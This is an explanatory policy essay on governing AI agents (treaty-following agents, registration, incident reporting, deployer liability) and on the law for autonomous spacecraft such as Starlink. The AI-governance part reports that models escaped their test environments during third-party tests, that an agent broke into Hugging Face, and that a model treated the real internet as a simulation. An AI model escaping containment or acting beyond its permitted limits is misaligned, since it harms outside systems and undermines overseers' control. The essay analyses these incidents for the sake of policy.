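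### Agents that refuse to break a treaty

*Treaty-Following AI* proposes that states build their agents to obey instructions unless doing so would breach a designated treaty. Suppose states A and B have agreed by treaty not to attack hospitals, and an officer in A tells an agent to shut down a list of computers. The agent checks each planned action against the treaty, finds that one of the computers runs a hospital ward, and refuses to shut that one down.

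States tend to resist ordinary monitoring because it could expose military secrets. If one state could confirm that another's agents were built to refuse certain actions, it would have less need to watch each operation, and the other state wouldn't have to reveal everything its agents do. *Treaty-Following AI* also argues that the law should attribute these agents' actions to the states that deploy them. It rejects making the agents legal persons, which could be counterproductive.

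The agents have to interpret a treaty consistently, even when its wording is vague, and keep refusing to violate it when their own operators pressure them. Inspectors from the other side or an international body could test a model with planted cases. They would also need proof that the model in use is the one they tested, which is difficult to get because a state can secretly alter a copy of the software.

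An agent also has to identify correctly what it is attacking. The model that kept describing the real internet as a simulation could have applied every rule in a treaty and still concluded that no real hospital was at risk. The proposal also would not help the hospital in the example, because it covers only agents that states deploy. Governments could extend it by requiring private companies to use agents that meet the same requirements, but they would then have to check thousands of companies instead of a few armies.

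### A convention on cyberweapons and AI

States could instead ban certain attacks. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called for a "Digital Geneva Convention" in 2017, under which governments would promise not to attack civilian infrastructure and an independent organisation would investigate who was behind any attacks. A version for AI could add a ban on agents that choose their own targets or spread without a person's approval. It could also require each state to make its companies contain dangerous agents, which would give country B a claim against country A if A had no such rules.

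The usual model for a ban on cyberweapons is the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose inspectors visit factories and have verified the destruction of declared stockpiles. Such verification depends on finding and counting weapons, but nobody can count the copies of a program. An agent that finds vulnerabilities for an attacker can also find them for defenders who want to fix them. A ban would probably not have covered any of the 2026 incidents, because the models involved were general-purpose products or prototypes rather than weapons.

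A convention that banned conduct, such as disabling a hospital, would not need to define a weapon. Investigators would still have to establish who was responsible for a violation, and the governments with the best evidence are often reluctant to reveal how they got it. The strongest objection to a convention is that a state could secretly keep its attack agents and expect not to be caught, leaving states that complied worse off.

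### Identification and registration

Under a registration scheme, whoever deploys an agent would prove their identity to a registrar, which would issue a digital certificate. The agent would use the certificate to sign its requests, much as a secure website uses one to prove that it controls its address. A hospital's computers, for example, could check the signature automatically, admit the agents they recognise and refuse the rest. If a registered agent misbehaved, the hospital could ask the registrar who was responsible, and the registrar could cancel the certificate.

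The cryptography for the scheme already exists, but the scheme also needs deployers to protect their signing keys, registrars in different countries to trust each other's checks, and enough websites to require a signature. British regulators have begun with the narrower question of how to verify that an agent has a user's permission to act, for instance when it approves a payment. Their consultation closed in August, according to Wright.

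An agent that breaks into a system doesn't present a certificate, so registration would have done little to identify the intruder at Hugging Face. Registration would mainly help by making unsigned agents stand out more once most legitimate ones had signatures. For break-ins, it would help more if developers kept records of what their agents do and had to search those records when a victim supplied evidence. This fails if the attacker runs a downloaded model on private computers, because no developer then has any records.

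### Shared incident reporting

Airlines and their regulators share reports of near misses so that others can avoid the same mistake. AI developers could likewise report the date, model, cause and harm of each incident to a common body, leaving out details that would help an attacker. The body would quickly warn other developers and publish a shorter version of each report. The OECD's incident monitor is already a public record, but it is only a starting point. Its entry on the Meta case, *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026), is an AI-generated summary.

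Developers might have prevented some of the harm by sharing information faster. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all escaped their test environments during tests with Irregular, the firm also involved in Google's incident. The first developer to discover a faulty test environment could have warned the others.

A developer can report only what it detects, so it needs complete records and a reliable way to search them. Anthropic's first search missed a whole set of records. A regulator could compare companies' reports with victims' reports, and could send in outside investigators with the kind of access METR has negotiated. In the United States, a letter from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called for federal disclosure duties and for standards for testing and containment.

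The main objection is that companies have the most reason to stay silent about their worst incidents. OpenAI's missing report shows that a legal duty alone isn't enough. Lower penalties for companies that report promptly and much higher ones for those that conceal incidents would help, although a company that expects never to be identified may still stay silent.

### Liability for the deployer

Liability would hold the company that damaged the hospital responsible more directly than the other proposals would. Under a strict rule, whoever deploys an agent pays for the damage it does to outsiders, even if nobody was careless. The hospital would not have to prove that an employee chose it as a target or explain why the agent strayed. A court would need records that connect the damage to the agent and the agent to its deployer. Insurers could inspect a company's containment measures before insuring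 it.

Such a rule has to specify who the deployer is. Semafor reports that after the 2026 incidents, developers pointed to a "misconfiguration" involving Irregular, while Irregular stressed that this was not a "sandbox escape or a sophisticated cyber action". Victims shouldn't have to settle that dispute to be compensated, so the law could make the developer that ordered the test pay them first, then let it recover some of the money from its contractor.

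Europe's new product liability rules don't go this far. Only individuals can claim under them, so an injured patient might succeed but the hospital could not. A developer may also argue that it lost control of the product against its will. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, asked in Soares's article whether it should be enough for a company to say it didn't want the incident to happen, or whether someone should examine what the company did to prevent it.

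Some developers might respond to strict liability by testing less, which would leave dangerous abilities undiscovered until after release. That is a reason to require tests as well, rather than to leave victims to bear the losses. The more serious objection is that a hospital can't sue a deployer it can't identify, or collect from one whose courts ignore foreign judgments. Suppose an accident is certain to cause €10 million of damage unless a company spends €3 million on containment, and victims have a one in five chance of collecting. The company expects to pay €2 million if it does nothing, so it saves money by skipping containment. If better records and compulsory reporting raised the victims' chances to two in five, the expected payment would be €4 million, and the company would save money by paying for containment.

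## Autonomous systems in outer space

The 1967 Outer Space Treaty makes states responsible for their companies' activities in space, whereas a government usually bears no responsibility when a private company's software causes damage abroad over the internet. When the treaty was written, controllers on the ground directed most of what a spacecraft did, but software on board now makes many of those decisions.

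### What spacecraft decide for themselves

The largest example is Starlink, SpaceX's fleet of more than 10,000 internet satellites. Software moves a Starlink satellite automatically when the risk of a collision gets too high. In a report to the Federal Communications Commission, the American regulator, SpaceX (2026) counted 207,152 such manoeuvres between December 2025 and May 2026, or about one every 76 seconds. *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly* (Pultarova, 2026) gives a total of over 355,000 for the whole year.

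Signals reach these satellites almost instantly, so the main reason for automation is the number of decisions. If a person spent half an hour on each manoeuvre, SpaceX would need about 70 people working eight hours every day, not counting time spent on warnings that lead to no manoeuvre.

A radio signal takes between about 3 and 22 minutes to reach Mars, so a driver on Earth would see a rock in front of a rover minutes late, and the command to stop would take just as long to arrive. NASA's Perseverance rover therefore steers around obstacles by itself, and did so for 88% of the distance it drove in its first Martian year.

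Satellites that observe the Earth have little time to choose what to photograph. In a 2025 test, the small satellite CogniSAT-6 looked at the ground ahead, detected clouds and decided within 90 seconds where to point its camera. A mistake there means a lost picture, but a mistake can do far more damage when one spacecraft approaches another to inspect, repair or remove it. In June 2024 a spacecraft from the Japanese company Astroscale was circling a discarded rocket stage at about 50 metres when it detected a problem with its alignment and backed away without a command. War on the Rocks argues that existing law gives too little guidance on consent and liability when software decides how to approach another object.

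### One avoidance decision

Suppose that tracking data show two satellites passing 300 metres apart in twelve hours. Neither position is exact. Let *d* be the predicted distance between them, σ the typical error in that prediction (here 100 metres), and *R* the distance between their centres at which they would touch (here 10 metres). If the error is similar in every direction and much larger than the satellites, the probability of a collision is roughly:

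(*R*² / 2σ²) × e^(−*d*² / 2σ²)

This gives about 1 in 18,000. The usual industry threshold is 1 in 10,000, so many operators would do nothing. SpaceX's threshold is 3 in 10 million, so a Starlink satellite would move.

Nearly all such manoeuvres are unnecessary. Tommaso Sgobba, who directs an association for space safety, told Pultarova that satellites are "frequently dodging ghosts", because nobody can predict the drag of the upper atmosphere well. Better tracking would help. If the typical error were 50 metres instead of 100, the probability of a collision would fall to about 3 in 10 billion and neither operator would move. But if an operator reports an error of 50 metres when it is really 100, the calculation will understate a risk that should have triggered a manoeuvre. SpaceX complains that some operators report unrealistically small errors.

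A satellite can avoid a collision with a small change in speed if it manoeuvres early. A change of one centimetre per second made twelve hours ahead shifts it about 1.3 kilometres along its orbit by the time of the encounter. For a 600-kilogram satellite with an efficient electric thruster and an exhaust speed of 25 kilometres per second, this takes about a quarter of a gram of propellant (600 × 0.01 / 25,000 kilograms), and the same amount again to return. SpaceX's newer satellites average 46 manoeuvres a year, which would use about 22 grams at this rate. Bela, writing in the South China Morning Post, notes that manoeuvres shorten a satellite's life. The loss is small in this example, but a chemical thruster would use about ten times as much propellant, and a late manoeuvre has to be larger.

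The threshold again reflects how bad each error is. If moving removes the risk, a threshold of 1 in 10,000 implies that a collision is about 10,000 times as bad as a needless manoeuvre, while SpaceX's implies that it is about 3.3 million times as bad. SpaceX's choice is easier to defend if harm to others counts, because debris from one collision can threaten other operators' satellites for years.

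### When both satellites move

If two satellites are on course to collide and the software on each responds by climbing 500 metres, they will still collide, whereas a climb by only one would separate them. Airliners avoid this problem because their collision-warning systems exchange signals and instruct one pilot to climb and the other to descend. Satellites have no common system of this kind, and the law firm CMS points out that the 1967 Outer Space Treaty contains no right-of-way rules.

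Operators have to make their own arrangements to avoid collisions. When another company's satellite passes through Starlink's orbits, SpaceX usually agrees that the other company will act first, well ahead of the encounter, and that SpaceX will take over as the encounter gets closer. If the other satellite doesn't move far enough, the Starlink satellite still has time to move. SpaceX says that outside such agreements, other satellites moved to avoid Starlink satellites fewer than 20 times in six months.

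These agreements depend on operators sharing their planned paths. According to SpaceX, many don't, and Chinese and Russian operators often share neither paths nor contact details. New satellites can also be missing from the US military's catalogue for a day to several weeks after launch. SpaceX has an interest in this account because it wants regulators to impose the same reporting on its competitors. It reported that an Astroscale spacecraft had made an unannounced manoeuvre, but Astroscale said it had given notice and followed Japanese guidelines, according to TechRider's *Starlink a evitat peste 300.000 de coliziuni ale sateliților în 2025* (2026). No international traffic authority exists to establish who was right.

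Satellites can still collide after an avoidance manoeuvre. Hugh Lewis, an astronautics professor at the University of Birmingham, told Pultarova that a manoeuvre reduces the chance of a collision to about one in a million, and that Starlink may have made a million manoeuvres by June 2027. On those figures, the chance of at least one collision would be about 63%. But Starlink satellites already manoeuvre at risks below one in a million, so Lewis's figure is probably too pessimistic for many encounters. If each manoeuvre left a risk of one in 10 million, the chance of at least one collision over a million manoeuvres would still be about 10%, which is too high to ignore.

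SpaceX has applied to expand its fleet to 100,000 satellites. Doubling the number of satellites in a region roughly quadruples the pairs that could collide, so Sgobba wants companies to tell regulators before launch how many manoeuvres they expect and whether their satellites can perform them. This would require few resources, and the regulator could later compare the forecast with what happened. Lewis favours keeping constellations in separate orbits, which would be safer but would let the first company in an orbit exclude later ones.

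### What the treaties require

Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty makes a state internationally responsible for its national activities in space, including those of private companies. The state must also authorise a company's activities and supervise them continually. If a company's spacecraft hits another country's satellite, that country therefore doesn't have to show that a government controlled the company.

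The space lawyer Jesús Bernal Allende, interviewed in Kratos' *How Is Space Law Adapting to Autonomous Missions?*, argues that continuing supervision doesn't work when thousands of satellites act faster than anyone can review. His argument holds if supervision means checking every manoeuvre, but the Outer Space Treaty doesn't define the term. A regulator could instead supervise by setting limits in the licence, requiring software tests before launch and after each update, and inspecting the records. SpaceX's reports to the FCC are a modest example of such supervision, but SpaceX volunteered to provide them, and few other operators have to report their manoeuvres.

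The Liability Convention of 1972 sets two standards. One is absolute liability for damage on the ground or to aircraft in flight, which means the launching state pays even if nobody was careless. In 1978 the Soviet satellite Cosmos 954 scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada. Canada claimed about C$6 million, and the Soviet Union eventually paid C$3 million. This standard applies whether a person or software causes the crash.

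Under the Liability Convention, a state pays for damage in orbit only if the damage was its fault or the fault of people for whom it is responsible. The convention doesn't define fault. Only states can bring claims, and Solicitors Journal's *The Space Collision Crisis* notes that a claims commission's decision is binding only if the parties agree. The convention doesn't cover damage to a launching state's own nationals, so if a Starlink satellite destroyed an American company's satellite, the company would have to rely on American law. According to Stanford Law School's *Who Takes Out the Trash in Space?* (2025), nobody has been held liable for a debris collision in space, so there is little precedent.

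The space treaties help even less when AI in orbit causes harm without a collision. Some companies plan to run AI in orbiting data centres. The state that registers such a spacecraft keeps jurisdiction over it, but the GDPR would apply to an EU bank that used one to assess loans, wherever the computer was. According to the National Law Review, the treaties were written for physical harm and state actors, so they would not help a borrower who was wrongly refused a loan.

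### A collision after an update

Suppose a company in country A operates a satellite that it launched from country B. Two years later, a supplier in country C writes an update that changes how the satellite ranks collision warnings. The satellite does not respond to a serious warning and destroys a satellite belonging to country D.

States A and B count as launching states because the term includes a state that arranges a launch and one that provides the site. State C doesn't, even though its company wrote the faulty code. *Autonomizing Outer Space* (Li, 2025, UC Irvine Law Review) argues that assigning liability this way can be unfair in either direction. A state might escape liability by arguing that the software acted autonomously and the state breached no standard of care, or it might have to pay merely because it provided the launch site.

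D then has to prove fault. Bernal Allende would look at the design and deployment of the software and ask whether the operator could have foreseen the result from what the system was built to optimise. If the update rewarded saving fuel, for example, the operator should have expected it to ignore some warnings. This is a sensible way to interpret fault, but the convention doesn't require a claims commission to adopt it. The likely results vary with what went wrong:

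| Cause of the collision | Could D prove fault? |
|---|---|
| The operator installed the update without testing it | Probably |
| The operator tested the update, but not in this kind of encounter | Depends on how much testing was reasonable |
| The software learned in orbit to delay manoeuvres, and the operator set no limits | Probably, if D can get the records |
| The software learned a harmful habit despite sensible limits and monitoring | Probably not |
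| Both satellites moved as designed, into each other | Very uncertain, because no rule said which should yield |

In the fourth case, D may have to bear the whole loss even though its own satellite operated properly. But if a fragment of A's satellite fell on a house in D, A would have to pay for the damage no matter how careful the operator had been.

D also needs to know which version of the software was running and what data it received. The operator holds those records, and the convention gives D no general right to demand them. Bernal Allende says that if logs are missing, every decision made during the gap "gets presumed invalid until proven otherwise". This presumption would give operators a strong reason to keep records, but the treaties don't contain it.

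### Interference with satellites

An attacker can cause a collision without touching a satellite, because satellites depend on commands from the ground, tracking data and software updates. If an attacker blocks a command to avoid another satellite, the other satellite's operator sees only that the first one did not change course, and may think the collision was deliberate. Attackers can also disrupt the services that satellites provide. On the day Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, hackers disabled tens of thousands of ground modems on Viasat's KA-SAT network. People in several countries lost their internet connection, and a German company lost remote contact with about 5,800 wind turbines, although the satellite was undamaged.

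In *Cyber–Space Governance*, Goffin and Huskaj argue that one international system should manage collisions and cyber interference. Their proposed treaty would create a centre with the power to order a satellite to move within a set time. The treaty would also set minimum distances between satellites and rules on which one yields. Operators would have to authenticate commands, protect tracking data and report attacks. If somebody corrupted the catalogue of satellite positions, operators would follow agreed "hold" rules on when to suspend manoeuvres.

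The case for combining the two is strong, since an order to move is useful only if the satellite can tell it from a forged one. But such a centre would be an attractive target, and a false order from it could affect many operators at once. Goffin and Huskaj also want humans to approve some decisions. Starlink satellites make more than 1,000 manoeuvres a day, so people could review only a small share, such as those for unusually risky encounters or encounters that involve military satellites.

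The political obstacles are larger. Goffin and Huskaj, who base their argument on treaties, policies and twelve academic articles, cite American policy that shows little willingness to let an international body control traffic. Armed forces are also reluctant to reveal exact orbits. But cooperation is possible on a smaller scale. In 2026, 21 civilian operators from the EU and Norway and 14 military ones agreed on a list of shared requirements for traffic management, according to The Brussels Times' *Civilian, military operators unite in EU space traffic management milestone*.

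### From scholarship to law

The EU Space Act is the only draft legislation among the main proposals for changing these rules. The others are scholarship or professional opinion.

Li proposes broadening the Liability Convention's definition of the launching state to cover more of those involved, reconsidering absolute liability for autonomous systems, and writing standards of care for AI. The third proposal is the most useful, because D would know what it has to prove. The second is riskier, because people on the ground can't protect themselves from falling satellites and shouldn't receive less compensation because software was in control. Li cites other scholars who see no particular difficulty in applying absolute liability to autonomous spacecraft. Amending the convention would be slow, and an amendment binds only the states that accept it.

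Setting standards of care may not require amending the Liability Convention. The convention does not define fault, so a claims commission could judge an operator against widely accepted guidelines. This is the best argument for the softer approach in *Balancing Innovation and Responsibility* (2024), a study by a working group of the International Institute of Space Law that is not the institute's formal position. The study considers a UN resolution on AI in space, a permanent working group, and AI guidelines within an international code of conduct. It also draws on aviation law, under which an international organisation adopts common technical standards. Governments tried to negotiate a code of conduct for space and failed in 2015, so agreeing on one that includes AI guidelines may be no easier.

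Bernal Allende thinks a comprehensive treaty could be counterproductive, because a few states could block it and technology would overtake it. In Kratos' *Beyond Do No Harm*, he proposes that willing operators and states start with a public registry of what each autonomous system may do. Before an encounter, an operator could look up whether the other satellite is likely to yield. Any agreement its software made with another satellite would bind the operator, as long as it fell within the registered limits. A guarantee fund would pay victims before anyone settled who was to blame. The registry would address the problem of both satellites moving more directly than a change to liability law would, but someone would have to check that the software in orbit matches its entry. The registry would be called IURUS, which is also the name of the consulting firm Bernal Allende runs.

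The European Commission proposed the EU Space Act in June 2025 to replace differing national rules on safety, resilience and sustainability. In May 2026, member states had still not settled the act's scope or its treatment of satellites with both civilian and military uses, according to the Office of Space Commerce's *EU Space Act Update (May 2026)*. The European Parliament's industry committee approved its version on 19 November 2026 by 72 votes to one, with two abstentions, according to WH Partners' *One Small Step For The EU Space Act* (2026). Key4biz's *Eu Space Act, ok dalla Commissione Itre dell'Europarlamento* reports that the committee also agreed to open negotiations with the other EU institutions.

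Under the committee's version, certain licence applications would count as approved if the authority missed its deadline. Unless the exceptions cover safety, an autonomous satellite could go into orbit before anyone had finished checking its software, which would be hard to reconcile with the duty to authorise under Article VI. The committee would also move cybersecurity into the EU's general rules, known as NIS2, to avoid duplication. The law firm Gleiss Lutz reports that the member states' text leaves out companies that provide collision avoidance services, although a bad warning from one of them could send many satellites the wrong way.

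The act would also cover foreign operators that sell satellite data or services in the EU. A dozen American officials objected to this in Brussels on the day of the vote, according to UNN's *US opposed the EU’s new space law*. The committee would recognise another country's rules as equivalent for at most five years, and only if that country opened its market to European operators. Because the EU can restrict access to European customers, it has leverage over SpaceX that a UN guideline lacks. It has much less leverage over operators that sell nothing in Europe, and five of the ten objects that Starlink satellites dodged most often, according to SpaceX's latest report, were Chinese.
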